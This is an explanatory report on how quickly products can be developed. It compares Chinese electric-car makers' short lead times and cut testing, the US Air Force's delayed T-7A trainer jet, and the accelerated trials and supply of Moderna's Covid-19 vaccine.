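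McKinsey's *Racing to EV production* puts the lead time of Chinese electric-car makers at about 24 months, against up to 45 for mass-market manufacturers. Carscoops (2026), citing Bloomberg, also says that Chinese companies typically take about two years, and established Western companies three to five. Mwanaspoti's *How China's new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla*, a Reuters story, reports as little as 18 months for a new or redesigned model, and some companies have tried to reach 12.

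It is often unclear which starting point is used to measure development time. A spokesman for General Motors complained in WardsAuto's *Detroit Faster on Its Feet* that "everybody measures it differently". Developing a car in 18 months from the first concept would be remarkable, but Japanese companies were already close to 18 months from a design freeze in the 1990s.

Foreign companies' speed in China is harder to attribute to differences in definitions. Renault developed its electric Twingo there in 21 months, and Volkswagen took 24 months to develop a car with the Chinese company Xpeng. At the parts maker Bosch, engineers in Suzhou redesigned an electrical connector in six months, about half the time its German teams would have needed, according to people quoted in Transport Topics' *'China Speed' Is the Global Auto Industry's New Benchmark*. These are Western firms, so Chinese speed can't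 depend mainly on technology that only Chinese firms have.

Suppliers account for some of the saving. McKinsey's *Automotive product development* attributes three to four months of it to vertical integration (making more parts in-house) and a strong supply strategy, and one to four months to better preparation of moulds and dies. These add up to four to eight months, about a fifth to two fifths of the 21-month gap between McKinsey's two lead times. The ranges are rough, and the savings may overlap.

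A company also has less to design and test if it reuses a platform, the set of basic structures and components that several models share. In the 1990s Japanese companies could already engineer a variant in 12 months if it shared 60–90% of its parts with an existing car. Chinese companies combine reuse with simulation and parallel work.

They have also separated a car's software from its hardware, so that programmers don't have to wait for the finished car. An executive at the state-owned carmaker SAIC said that this, together with over-the-air updates, can cut development to 18–20 months, and software development alone to 6–8 months. But if a company adds a promised function by update after the sale, the reported development time leaves out part of the work.

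The effects of working hours and management are harder to measure. Longer hours may well explain part of Bosch's result, but so might nearby suppliers or quicker decisions. Stephen Dyer of the consultancy AlixPartners credits flatter hierarchies and a willingness to proceed before all the tests are complete. According to the firm's figures, reported by TechSpot, Chinese electric-car makers drive about 600,000 kilometres in durability tests on average, while foreign brands typically drive about 3 million. Some of the speed therefore comes from less testing.

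The Chinese industry expects AI to cut development from the usual two years to 18 months, mainly by speeding up digital checks of designs and components. That would make development 1.33 times as fast overall. Nissan's finance chief, Jérémie Papin, says that getting from digital models to physical production still takes an "incompressible" 12 months or so. If he is right, AI could at most double the speed of a 24-month project, even if it did all the earlier work instantly.

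### Do customers do the testing?

Critics say that Chinese companies have saved time by leaving their customers to find the faults. Li Fenggang, the general manager of Beijing Hyundai, accused some brands of skipping tests and turning buyers into "test drivers", according to China Daily's *'Fast-track' NEVs face tighter grip over safety flaws* (2026). Li runs a competitor, but others in the industry also describe pressure to cut testing. In *Building a Car in 12 Months?* (2026), Wang Xianbin of the research firm Gasgoo says that some suppliers now get only three to four months to develop and check a part, and that when a project is still late after every other cut, verification is the only thing left to cut.

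China Daily describes several cases. One manufacturer ran 2,000 of 10,000 door-handle tests on real handles and simulated the rest. During a heatwave in Chongqing in the summer of 2026, many owners of one brand of electric car reported leaking air suspension, and some cars sank on one side. That autumn, brackets holding the brake pedal broke in the V800, a luxury model from a brand that the technology company Huawei formed with the carmaker JAC. Investigators had not established the cause when the newspaper reported it in October. Zhu Xichan, a professor of automotive engineering, attributes complaints about rust to skipped humidity and corrosion tests.

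These cases make the objection plausible, but they don't show that quickly developed cars fail more often. Showing that would require comparing failure rates for cars of similar age and price that took different lengths of time to develop. The Japanese projects of the 1980s are a reason not to assume that faster development makes cars less reliable, because their cars were quicker to develop and at least as reliable. Those companies saved time by waiting less and redoing less work, whereas a company that cuts a durability test also learns less about its car.

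Manufacturers partly concede the point. Li Xueyong, a vice-president of Chery, China's largest car exporter, wrote that there are "some development timelines we cannot afford to shortcut". But Geely's chairman, Li Shufu, told Chinese television that it may be unrealistic to ask companies to slow down while all of them are fighting to get ahead.

Fast development also makes it easier to correct mistakes. S&P Global reports that Chinese companies change a design within weeks or months of crash, security and repair tests, where others might wait for the next version of the car. They can also repair software remotely, though not physical faults such as broken brackets or rust. In September 2025 the electronics company Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 of its SU7 saloons over a weakness in their motorway driver assistance, and corrected it with an update.

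### A year of weather

Chinese regulators have largely sided with the critics. In August 2026 they began a year-long inspection campaign, and on 10 October four agencies published draft rules on design and testing. Gasgoo's *China to Tighten Vehicle Approval Rules* (2026) lists the main requirements. Reliability tests would have to cover at least 30,000 kilometres, and tests of how a car withstands its environment would have to last at least a year and include two winters and one summer. Driver-assistance software would need trials in real vehicles under both ordinary and extreme conditions. The agencies would refuse approval to a model without adequate tests. They took comments until 10 November and proposed to apply the rules to new applications from 1 January 2027.

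The year of weather testing is much harder to shorten than the distance. A car that covers 500 kilometres a day reaches 30,000 in two months, but extra engineers or test cars don't make winter come sooner. To sell a car 18 months after starting work, a company would need test cars within six months, and to sell one after 12 months it would need them on the first day, even before allowing for the regulators' own review.

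Under the draft, companies may test out of season or in climate chambers if the results are at least as good as those from the road, but they must use real vehicles wherever conditions are hard to reproduce. A better climate chamber could therefore save more time than better design software, though how much more will depend on what evidence the regulators accept.

Driver assistance has run into separate limits. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), 70.5% of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 assistance by July 2026. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver stays responsible. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over on request. The industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models only in December 2025. One of them, made by BAIC, then began supervised trials on designated roads, and its fleet had covered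 just over 150,000 kilometres by mid-October 2026.

Since early 2025 companies have had to register a software update with the authorities before sending it to cars, and changes to automated driving functions also need the ministry's approval. This makes it harder to sell a car first and finish its software later.

Regulation can also remove a bottleneck. Some new products could not easily get approval because they did not fit the existing national standards. On 5 December 2026, National Business Daily reported that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had created a separate approval route for these products, which opens in January 2027 (*工业和信息化部发布汽车创新技术准入管理办法*, 2026). Companies must finish testing before they apply, and approval normally lasts no more than three years. They must also monitor the cars on the road and report every quarter. The ministry thus accepts that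 it will learn some things only after the cars are sold, but requires manufacturers to look for them.

### Finding buyers

Faster development has filled the Chinese market with new cars. Companies launched a record 167 models in 2025, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026), and analysts expected 173 in 2026. The average Chinese electric or plug-in hybrid model on sale in China is 1.6 years old, compared with 5.4 years for foreign brands. But the number of buyers has not kept pace. China Daily reported that China's car sales fell 8.4% in September 2026. If more models share the same buyers, each has to recover its development costs from fewer sales, and some may not recover them.

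Many Chinese companies have turned to exports, where the limits are mostly political and commercial. In 2024 the United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100%, and the European Union added up to 35.3 percentage points to its normal 10% tariff. A tariff can price a car out of the market or force the company to build a factory abroad first, though it doesn't make the car take longer to develop. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department banned cars with Chinese software for outside connections and automated driving, starting with the 2027 model year.

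Each market also has its own technical rules. In the European Union, a national authority has to approve a new type of car before anyone can sell it, and a Chinese approval does not count. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars but remain liable for recalls. A company can prepare for several markets at once, but it then needs more test cars and variants. Frequent redesigns add work because a change to an approved part may need a new assessment.

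Then the company needs dealers, mechanics and a stock of spare parts. Customers may hesitate to buy from an unfamiliar brand if they don't know who will repair the car in eight years or what it will be worth by then. Rapid model changes can make this worse, because the company has to stock parts for more versions and last year's car looks old sooner. Money can help the company set up showrooms and warehouses, but building a record of reliability takes years of ordinary use.

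Renault's Twingo avoids most of these limits. The company developed the car quickly in China but builds it in Slovenia, so the European Union's tariffs on imported cars don't apply. It sells the car through its existing dealers.

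## The T-7A trainer jet: digital design, then years of testing

Chinese carmakers save time partly by simulating tests that other companies run on real cars. The US Air Force hoped for a similar gain from the T-7A Red Hawk, a two-seat jet for training fighter and bomber pilots. Boeing and the Swedish company Saab designed it with digital tools, and a prototype flew within three years. The first student pilots are due to fly the aircraft in spring 2028, more than eleven years after that flight.

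### Three years to a first flight

In *digital engineering*, designers, suppliers and the factory work from a shared, detailed computer model instead of exchanging drawings and documents. Engineers can simulate how a change to one part affects the others, and suppliers can make parts directly from the model. The T-7A is the Air Force's first aircraft designed and built by all-digital methods, according to *Air Force greenlights T-7A Red Hawk for production following Milestone C*, a statement from AFLCMC, the centre that manages the service's aircraft purchases.

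By 2019 Boeing was boasting that these methods had "revolutionized" aircraft design, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Rejiggers T-7 Plan Again*. Boeing said it went from drawing board to first flight in three years. Its two prototypes first flew in late 2016, so design must have begun around the end of 2013. The Air Force had been planning a new trainer since 2011 and signed a contract worth up to $9.2 billion in September 2018.

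Digital design also sped up assembly. Suppliers now drill the holes where large parts join, and do it so precisely that Boeing's workers don't have to drill them by hand. Ford had a similar aim for its tooling at Willow Run. Boeing officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the method cut assembly hours for the test aircraft by 80% and raised quality by half (*Advanced Pilot Trainer*, 2023). These are the company's own figures and cover only a handful of aircraft, but even a much smaller saving would be useful over a planned fleet of 351.

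Defense Daily's *Boeing Wants to Scale Up T-7A Red Hawk Approach for Other Planes* reported that Boeing wanted to use the approach on other aircraft. At the time, most of the T-7A's testing was still to come.

### The escape system

The first long delay came from the ejection seats. When a pilot ejects from a T-7A, an explosive cord breaks a hole in the canopy and small rockets drive the seat out through it. To test this, engineers fix a cockpit to a sled on rails, put instrumented dummies in both seats, bring the sled up to speed and fire the seats. The tests are expensive and hard to organise.

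The safety standard had also become stricter. Until 2016 the Air Force allowed a 5% chance that an ejection would cause an incapacitating major injury. That year it set the same limit for moderate injuries such as concussion. The seat also had to suit a wider range of body sizes than older seats, partly so that more women could fly.

In 2023 the system still fell short, and GAO reported that the Air Force would not yet let its pilots fly the test aircraft. Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* reported that more than 15 months passed between a sled test in late 2021 and the next successful one in February 2023, and that officials wanted at least seven more. Faulty instruments had spoiled some of the earlier data.

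The formal qualification tests began only in April 2025. The 2025 edition of *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*, an annual review by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reports that the Air Force had completed 17 of 22 planned dynamic tests. The Air Force did not expect to finish qualifying the system until after it had approved production.

Most of this delay was technical, because Boeing did not yet know how to make a seat that met the standard and needed physical tests to find out.

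### Control at high angles of attack

In 2021 the Air Force disclosed that the T-7A had a problem with "wing rock", an unstable rolling motion, at high angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Fighter pilots use large angles in tight manoeuvres, so a trainer has to fly safely at them.

Boeing had to update the flight-control software several times. Brigadier General Douglas Wickert, who commanded the test wing at Edwards Air Force Base in California, was unwilling to hurry. He said that the T-38, the 60-year-old jet that the T-7A will replace, was dangerous, and that the Air Force did not want a replacement that was "just as dangerous". In January 2025 Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Boeing as saying that it had resolved the problem and was testing at angles of up to 30 degrees.

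The software was still unfinished after that. DOT&E later warned that the remaining tests, including some at high angles of attack, could still force changes to it. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), Boeing expected to need four more incremental releases and one further release before the aircraft had a usable initial capability. A programmer may be able to fix the code in days, but pilots still have to fly the new version in the conditions that caused trouble.

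### Too few aircraft and too few parts

A test programme with more aircraft can fly more each month. The Air Force ordered only five test aircraft in 2018, and received the first in November 2023 and the last two in late 2024. Boeing also had its two prototypes, but DOT&E found them so different from the later aircraft that it will not use their data in its final evaluation. The early first flight therefore saved less testing than it might have.

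In January 2025 the Air Force decided to buy four more test aircraft, built to the production standard. Luckenbaugh reported in *Air Force Puts Jet Trainer into Production While Developmental Testing Continues* (2026) that they would start to arrive in summer 2026, eight years after the contract.

GAO gives three main reasons for the latest delay in T-7A testing: extra engineering analysis, software that took longer than expected, and aircraft that were unavailable because of maintenance staffing problems and a lack of spare parts. Breaking Defense's *Inside the secret struggles of the Air Force's T-7 Red Hawk* (2026) describes mechanics taking parts from some aircraft to keep others flying. A backlog of analysis also left pilots with too few tests ready to fly, which more aircraft would not have fixed.

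Some faults were mundane. The outside access panels don't seal properly, so testers taped them up during climate trials. In June 2026 the aircraft still could not fly in rain.

Production aircraft were late as well. In its budget request of 2022, the Air Force planned to buy 14 in 2024 and 21 in 2025, but it bought none in either year. Its original schedule required a decision to start production by December 2023, but the approval came on 23 April 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *T-7 Red Hawk Moves into Production with $219M Contract to Boeing*. The first production aircraft is due in spring 2027.

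### How the dates moved

Initial capability is the point at which a first group of users can operate and maintain a new system. For the T-7A, it means 14 aircraft ready for pilot training. The Air Force decides on full-rate production later, when it has enough test results to buy in large numbers.

| Milestone | Earlier date | Revised date | When revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial capability | September 2024 | October–December 2025 | 2022 |
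| Initial capability | October–December 2025 | January–March 2027 | 2023 |
| Initial capability | January–March 2027 | January–March 2028 | 2024 |
| Initial capability | January–March 2028 | 2027 | January 2025 |
| Full-rate production, latest permitted date | September 2025 | January–March 2028 | After June 2022 |
| Full-rate production, planned date | January 2027 | January 2029 | July 2026 |

The September 2024 date comes from the 2018 contract. MiGFlug's *T-7A Full-Rate Production Slips to 2029* (2026) reported that GAO's July 2026 assessment showed the two-year slip in full-rate production. The slip takes the production decision well past the latest date the Air Force's schedule permitted. The Air Force still aims for initial capability in autumn 2027. Seck's *Too easy to fly?* (2026) reported in November that the aircraft could formally enter service in 2027.

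If it does, the lead time from the start of design will be almost 14 years. Suppose that older methods would have needed six years to reach the first flight instead of three. The whole process would then have taken 17 years, so digital design made it about 1.2 times as fast. Even if the design and the prototypes had taken no time, the Air Force would still have waited about 11 years.

Testing caused only part of that wait. In 2023 GAO reported that the programme was nearly ten years behind its first estimate. But the planned date for initial capability had slipped by only about two and a half years since the contract, so most of the delay must have come before Boeing signed it. GAO mentions delays in those earlier years from the Air Force's decisions about funding and priorities. The prototypes had already been flying for almost two years when Boeing signed the contract.

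### Kendall's judgement

In May 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, conceded that digital design had been "over-hyped". He said it was far more efficient than moving piles of documents around, but engineers could not use it to predict how an unfamiliar design would behave. "You end up having to do testing just as we always had", he told reporters.

Boeing's statement to Defense One covered only the escape system. The company said that February's sled test had succeeded, and that evaluating what tests turn up was "standard practice when developing a new aircraft". It gave much the same answer about the flight controls in 2025. Calling the delays normal for a new aircraft is a reasonable defence of Boeing's engineers, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier talk of a revolution.

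Kendall's explanation covers the seats and the wing rock well, but it doesn't explain the missing spare parts or why pilots had to wait for someone to analyse the previous flight.

### The contract as the culprit

Another explanation is that Boeing signed a bad contract and then had trouble with one subsystem. The development contract was largely fixed-price, so Boeing has to pay for most overruns, and each additional engineer, sled test or box of spare parts adds to its losses. Boeing had underbid, according to Defense One, and had lost more than $1 billion by May 2023. Its losses had reached $3.2 billion by June 2026.

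Boeing and the Air Force also disagreed about what the contract required Boeing to deliver. According to internal documents seen by Breaking Defense, Boeing failed to require suppliers to provide data on parts whose failure could kill someone. Without that data, the Air Force can't be sure that every such part meets its specification, so it expects to fly the first 82 aircraft with a "serious" airworthiness risk. One official told the publication that Boeing didn't know what it had built, so it took a very long time to work out what to do when a test exposed a problem.

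Two other Boeing programmes support this explanation. GAO reports that the new presidential aircraft, which are on a fixed-price contract that doesn't require digital engineering, are almost three years behind schedule. The MH-139A, a military version of a commercial helicopter that Boeing also supplies at a fixed price, will reach initial capability at least 14 months late. If Boeing runs late even on programmes with little new design, the limits of digital design can't explain all of the T-7A's delays.

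The escape system alone explains the delay less well. It held up the first flights by Air Force pilots, but they were flying by the end of 2023. Full-rate production then slipped another two years, and the three causes GAO lists for delayed testing do not include the ejection seats.

The contract probably accounts for much of the shortage of parts and staff. That makes the contract a non-technical bottleneck, which faster design did not remove. It also makes the T-7A poor evidence of how long testing has to take, because a company that was not losing money on every delay might have finished sooner.

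### How digital was it?

Supporters of digital engineering can also object that the Air Force never used the most useful part of it. A *digital twin* is a virtual copy of a product that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. A *digital thread* links data from design, testing, production and maintenance so that everyone who needs the data can see it. The T-7A programme has a digital model but, according to GAO, plans neither a twin nor a thread. GAO thinks a twin and a thread could have reduced the risk of building aircraft before testing is complete.

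People inside the programme disagree about how much the existing tools achieved. A source told Breaking Defense that the Air Force had "no digital anything for the T-7". Rodney Stevens, the official in charge of the Air Force's training aircraft, replied that digital tools had sped up design and made faster assembly possible. Both could be right, since Boeing may have had a good model for design and production while the Air Force lacked data for testing and maintenance.

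The B-21, a stealth bomber that Northrop Grumman also designed digitally, has a better reputation than the T-7A. The company won the contract in October 2015, and the bomber first flew eight years later, in November 2023. That is not obviously fast, though a stealth bomber is much harder to develop than a trainer. Much of the programme is secret, and GAO's assessment doesn't cover it, so outsiders can't tell whether it has had fewer problems in testing or only fewer that are public.

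GAO gives more detail on the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, a new transport aircraft that the Army has named a "pathfinder" for digital engineering. The programme received two virtual prototypes in July 2025, and the first flight is planned for early 2028. Army leaders want to start production 18 months earlier than planned, but the programme's analysis found that it could start as much as 18 months late. Even with the virtual prototypes, the rush to deliver a physical one has left less time to reduce its weight.

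By contrast, the F-15EX fighter went from the start of its programme to full-rate production within five years. It is an updated version of a fighter that first flew in the 1970s, and GAO attributes its speed to starting with mature technology. The Liberty ship also saved time this way.

### Twelve years on average

In 2019, the 82 major American weapons programmes tracked by GAO averaged 10 years from start to initial capability. By June 2025 the average was about 12 years for 79 programmes, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), although the Pentagon had rewritten its purchasing rules in 2020 to buy weapons faster. In GAO's July 2026 assessment, it was just over 12 years. The 43 programmes that have reached initial capability took 11 years on average, and the 17 that have not but have a date are expected to take more than 12. Another six, most of them long delayed, have not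 set new dates, so the average will probably rise further.

The T-7A's nine years from contract to initial capability would be rather good by this measure. But its designers had started nearly five years before the contract, and the average includes submarines, missiles and satellites, which are more complex than a trainer.

The averages show that better design software and a reform meant to speed up the process have not yet shortened it as a whole. This doesn't prove that digital tools fail to save time, because the set of programmes changes from year to year and GAO finds that few of them have a digital twin that meets its standards.

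### Could testing itself be faster?

GAO thinks it could. Its December 2025 review found that the rules for the Pentagon's two most expensive routes for buying weapons largely leave out practices that leading companies use, such as involving testers early, testing in repeated short cycles and giving testers access to digital twins. GAO examined eight current programmes and found no evidence that any had used these practices.

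Late reporting accounts for some of the lost time. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers had historically not shared their findings until someone had signed the final report, so engineers learned of faults later than they could have. Simulation can save time too. The Army's digital models of its vehicle test ranges let it run far more trials than it could on the ground, including in weather that the range doesn't have that day. In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered a more adaptable approach to testing, with less oversight. GAO finished its analysis before that order and has not assessed its effects.

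The auditors also warn against blaming tests for the problems they reveal. They say testing is often the "canary in the coal mine", showing that a programme's schedule was unrealistic from the start because it assumed good results. Faster tests would expose such errors sooner, but engineers would still have to correct them.

### Building before the tests are finished

The Air Force has chosen to start producing the T-7A before testing is finished, an approach called concurrency. It approved the first 14 production aircraft in April 2026, but most developmental testing will run until April 2028, and lower-priority tests until May 2029.

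The Air Force will also accept an aircraft roughly as capable as the T-38 and improve it later, rather than wait for every feature. Brigadier General Matthew Leard of its training command told Luckenbaugh that starting now lets instructors and mechanics learn the aircraft while testing continues, so the first students can start a year to 18 months earlier. A government official complained to Breaking Defense that this was not the next-generation trainer Congress had been promised.

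The Air Force risks owning aircraft that need expensive changes. According to GAO, a well-run programme can manage some overlap between two phases, such as development and testing, but overlapping development, testing and production can lead to a lot of rework.

The F-35 fighter shows the risks of concurrency. Lockheed Martin built jets with new computers, called TR-3, while engineers were still developing the software. Losey (2024) reported in *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects* that the Pentagon resumed deliveries in July 2024 although the problems continued. The 110 jets delivered that year were on average 238 days late, according to Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD's Largest Weapons Program* (2025), and the upgrade was not expected to provide full combat capability until 2026.

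Students will be among those flying the T-7A before its testing is complete. An army at war may try out a new weapon in combat because waiting is more dangerous, and Leard makes a similar argument about the ageing T-38, one of which crashed in May 2026. But inexperienced T-7A pilots, with an instructor seated behind them, will have to stay within limits that testers have not finished exploring.

To limit the risk, the Air Force will decide on each of the next two batches separately, in spring 2027 and early 2028. If tests reveal a serious fault in the meantime, it can buy fewer than the 23 aircraft it has requested for the second batch, or none, but it would still have to repair the first 14.

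## Covid-19 vaccines: how far trials, approval and supply could be compressed

Like Boeing's T-7A, vaccines can be designed quickly but usually take years to test, because developers must show in thousands of healthy people that a vaccine works and does little harm. In 2020 the American company Moderna did this testing in months, with a great deal of government help. It settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after the Chinese authorities shared the virus's genome on 11 January. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December.

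### Eleven months instead of eleven years

Companies normally test a vaccine on people in three phases. Phase 1 looks for a suitable dose and obvious dangers in a small group. Phase 2 continues this with up to several hundred people, and phase 3 measures whether vaccinated people fall ill less often, usually with thousands of participants. *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified* (Pronker, Weenen and colleagues, 2013) gives the average time each step took for vaccines in development between 1998 and 2009.

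| Step | Average vaccine (months) | Moderna's dates in 2020 | Moderna (months) | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, laboratory and animal work | 18 | 11 January–16 March | 2.1 | 8 |
| Phases 1 and 2 | 64 | 16 March–27 July | 4.4 | 15 |
| Phase 3, up to the application | 32 | 27 July–30 November | 4.1 | 8 |
| Regulator's review | 15 | 30 November–18 December | 0.6 | 25 |
| Total | 129 | | 11.2 | 11 |

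The total time fell so far because every step became much shorter. If phase 3 had taken its usual 32 months, the vaccine would have arrived after 39 months, only 3.3 times faster than average. The speed of the design hardly mattered, because the whole process would have taken only about 8% longer if Moderna had needed a month for it instead of two days.

The comparison somewhat overstates how much faster Moderna was than usual. An emergency authorisation requires less evidence than a full licence, which the FDA granted only on 31 January 2022. Development up to that date was about five times as fast as usual. Moderna was also among the quickest of many developers, while Pronker and colleagues averaged over projects whose durations varied widely. Vaccines against pandemic influenza, for instance, took about 8.5 years.

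### Work done before the pandemic

Moderna could design the vaccine in two days because researchers had already solved the hardest parts. The new virus shares more than 70% of its genetic sequence with the coronavirus that causes SARS, and both use a spike protein to enter human cells. Scientists knew from work on related coronaviruses how to hold the spike in the shape it has before it fuses with a cell, so that the immune system learns to recognise that shape. Researchers at NIAID, the US government's institute for infectious diseases, developed the stabilised spike for the vaccine, according to the institute's *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins*.

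Moderna's vaccine consists of messenger RNA (mRNA) inside tiny particles of fat. The mRNA carries instructions for the spike protein, which the recipient's own cells then make. A company can target a new virus by changing the instructions and keeping most of the manufacturing process. Moderna completed its first batch for human use on 7 February, tested it, and shipped it on 24 February. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Checking the batch and preparing the trial took longer than designing and making the vaccine.

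Regulators generally want results from animals before a company tests a vaccine on people. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that during the pandemic, some companies relied on data from earlier vaccines that used the same technology, or ran certain animal studies alongside the human trials. This was reasonable for a familiar technology but would have been harder to defend for an entirely new one. Like the Liberty ship, the vaccines were quick to develop partly because much of the work was done before the emergency.

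### Overlapping trials

Moderna ran all three trial phases but overlapped them. Phase 1 tested four dose levels in 120 people, and phase 2 compared two dose levels in 600. The company started phase 2 in May and phase 3 in July, and all three phases were still under way when the FDA considered the vaccine in December.

GAO found that every company in the American programme still collected early safety and antibody data from a small group before starting a large trial. The companies saved time by not waiting for the earlier trials to finish. They normally have good reason to wait, because only about 6% of vaccines that enter preclinical development reach the market, and starting an expensive phase 3 trial early can waste a lot of money. *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* attributes the change to large public investments and joint planning, which made companies willing to run steps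 in parallel instead of in sequence.

### Reviewing the results as they came in

In a *rolling review*, a regulator reads each part of an application as it becomes ready instead of waiting for the complete file. The European Medicines Agency began a rolling review of Moderna's vaccine in November 2020, and the European Union authorised it on 6 January 2021.

The FDA worked in a similar way. Moderna applied on 30 November with interim results and sent the final ones on 7 December. According to FDA's *Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document* (2020), agency staff independently checked the interim data. They had not checked all of the later data as thoroughly, but considered the evidence sufficient because the two sets agreed. The agency had also published its main requirements beforehand, so companies could design their trials without guessing what it would accept. A vaccine had to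 prevent at least 50% of cases, and the lower end of the margin of error had to be above 30%.

Part of the gain came from giving the application priority. A regulator can do this for a few urgent products, but not for every application.

### Making doses before anyone knew they worked

A company normally builds large-scale production only once it has good evidence that its vaccine works. *Manufacturing at risk* means producing doses before the trials are finished, knowing that the doses may be useless. This doesn't shorten the trials, but production no longer has to wait for them.

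The American government took over much of the financial risk through Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments begun in May 2020. By the end of that year it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. Moderna's president told Congress that in July 2020 the company was preparing for the future although it had no proof of efficacy (Hoge (2021), in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee*). By January 2021 five of the six companies in the programme had started commercial-scale production, though the FDA had authorised only two vaccines.

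The government also guaranteed that it would buy successful vaccines. It agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion, or $20 a dose, for 100 million doses once the company had a working vaccine. Under such a contract, the company still loses money if its vaccine fails but has a guaranteed buyer if it succeeds. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* puts the programme's total purchase orders at $29.2 billion. The government backed six vaccines of several types, accepting that some of the money would probably be wasted.

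### Waiting for people to fall ill

Phase 3 was harder to speed up. Moderna enrolled 30,418 adults at 99 sites in the United States. Half received the vaccine and half a placebo, in two injections 28 days apart. The researchers counted only Covid-19 cases that began at least 14 days after the second injection, so no participant's illness could count until six weeks after the first.

The main analysis required 151 cases among all the participants, because with only a few, the two groups could have differed by chance. How quickly cases accumulate depends on the number of participants and how fast the virus is spreading around them. The organisers could influence both. They gave priority to sites near expected outbreaks, and 82% of the participants had jobs that exposed them to infection. But recruitment takes time, and researchers cannot make an epidemic spread faster. If infections had been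 half as common, a trial of the same size would have needed roughly twice as long to collect its cases after the first six weeks.

Early in the pandemic, some researchers worried that countries would suppress the virus so well that their trials would have too few cases to show whether a vaccine worked (*Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines*). The United States did not have this problem. By 7 November the trial had recorded 95 cases, 90 in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group. Two weeks later there were 196, with 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group. Since the groups were the same size, the vaccine had prevented about 1 − 11/185, or 94%, of the cases. All 30 severe cases were in the placebo group.

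The FDA also wanted trials to follow participants for a median of at least two months after the second injection. Harmful reactions plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, and a shorter follow-up would have given little assurance that protection lasted.

This requirement meant that the typical participant had to be in the trial for at least about three months, with four weeks between injections and then two months of observation. Even if Moderna had injected all 30,000 people on 27 July, it would not have reached the two-month mark until late October, and it did reach it by 21 November. Unlimited staff would therefore have saved about a month. It would not have helped much either if cases had accumulated faster, because so many people were falling ill by November.

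Two months of observation left some questions about safety and lasting efficacy open. With about 15,000 people vaccinated, the trial would probably have missed a side effect that affects one person in 50,000. Doctors recognised a rare heart inflammation, mainly in young men, only after mass vaccination had begun. The efficacy result held up over the following months. *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults* reports efficacy of 93.2% after a median of 5.3 months.

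### Infecting volunteers on purpose

Researchers could have avoided the wait for natural infections by running *human challenge trials*, in which volunteers receive a vaccine or a placebo and doctors then expose them to the virus under close supervision. Since researchers control the exposure, they need far fewer people and can get an answer within weeks. In March 2020, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* that such trials replace conventional phase 3 testing. They thought this might save "many months". They accepted that volunteers could become severely ill or die, but argued that a faster vaccine could prevent much more harm.

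In earlier challenge trials with typhoid, doctors could cure participants with antibiotics, but they had no comparable treatment for Covid-19 in early 2020. Critics also questioned whether volunteers could give informed consent when so little was known about the disease. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, argued that the case for exposing volunteers rests on the benefit to society, so its supporters need grounds to expect, and not merely to think it possible, that a successful trial will lead to a vaccine being developed and used quickly.

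In October 2020 more than 100 scientists and other professionals, including 15 Nobel laureates, called for challenge trials in an open letter to the British health authorities. A government-funded study began in London in March 2021 with a handful of healthy people aged 18 to 30, according to *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform*. By then several countries were vaccinating their populations.

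A challenge trial could have saved Moderna at most the four months that phase 3 took, and in practice it would have saved less. Researchers first have to prepare a suitable stock of virus and find a dose that infects people reliably without making them too ill. A trial of young adults also provides little evidence about the elderly, who were most at risk. In Moderna's trial, efficacy was 86% among people aged 65 and over, compared with 96% among younger adults. The FDA would still have needed safety data, and it expected companies to follow well over 3,000 vaccinated people for at least a month after the last dose. A challenge trial would have brought the vaccine forward substantially only if the FDA had also accepted a shorter observation period.

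The American death toll from Covid-19 rose by about 153,000 in the eight weeks from 11 December 2020, so authorising a vaccine even a month earlier could have saved many lives. The number saved would have depended on how many doses were ready, and in late 2020 there were few.

### From authorisation to enough doses

Operation Warp Speed aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of that month, companies had released 63.7 million. GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) reports that the government had distributed 180.6 million doses by 27 March, of which people had received 147.8 million, and that it expected to have enough for every American adult by the end of May. Mass supply took about five more months after authorisation, longer than phase 3, even though manufacturers had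 started production early.

Many shortages were of materials. The fat particles in Moderna's vaccine contain four kinds of lipid, and few firms had made the specialised ones in large amounts. Manufacturers also competed for filters and the sterile plastic bags that line modern bioreactors, the vessels in which they make vaccines. Staff at one plant told GAO they waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that suppliers used to ship within a week. Skilled workers were scarce too. The government sped up visas for foreign technicians who were needed to install equipment, and officials asked for 16 defence staff to do quality control at two plants until the manufacturers could hire their own.

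By December 2020 US officials had given 18 supply contracts priority under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government require a supplier to fill certain orders first. This helped American manufacturers but made other customers wait longer. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by number of doses, publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo on exports of raw materials. American officials denied that there was an export ban, but the priority orders delayed supplies to a factory in India much as a ban would have.

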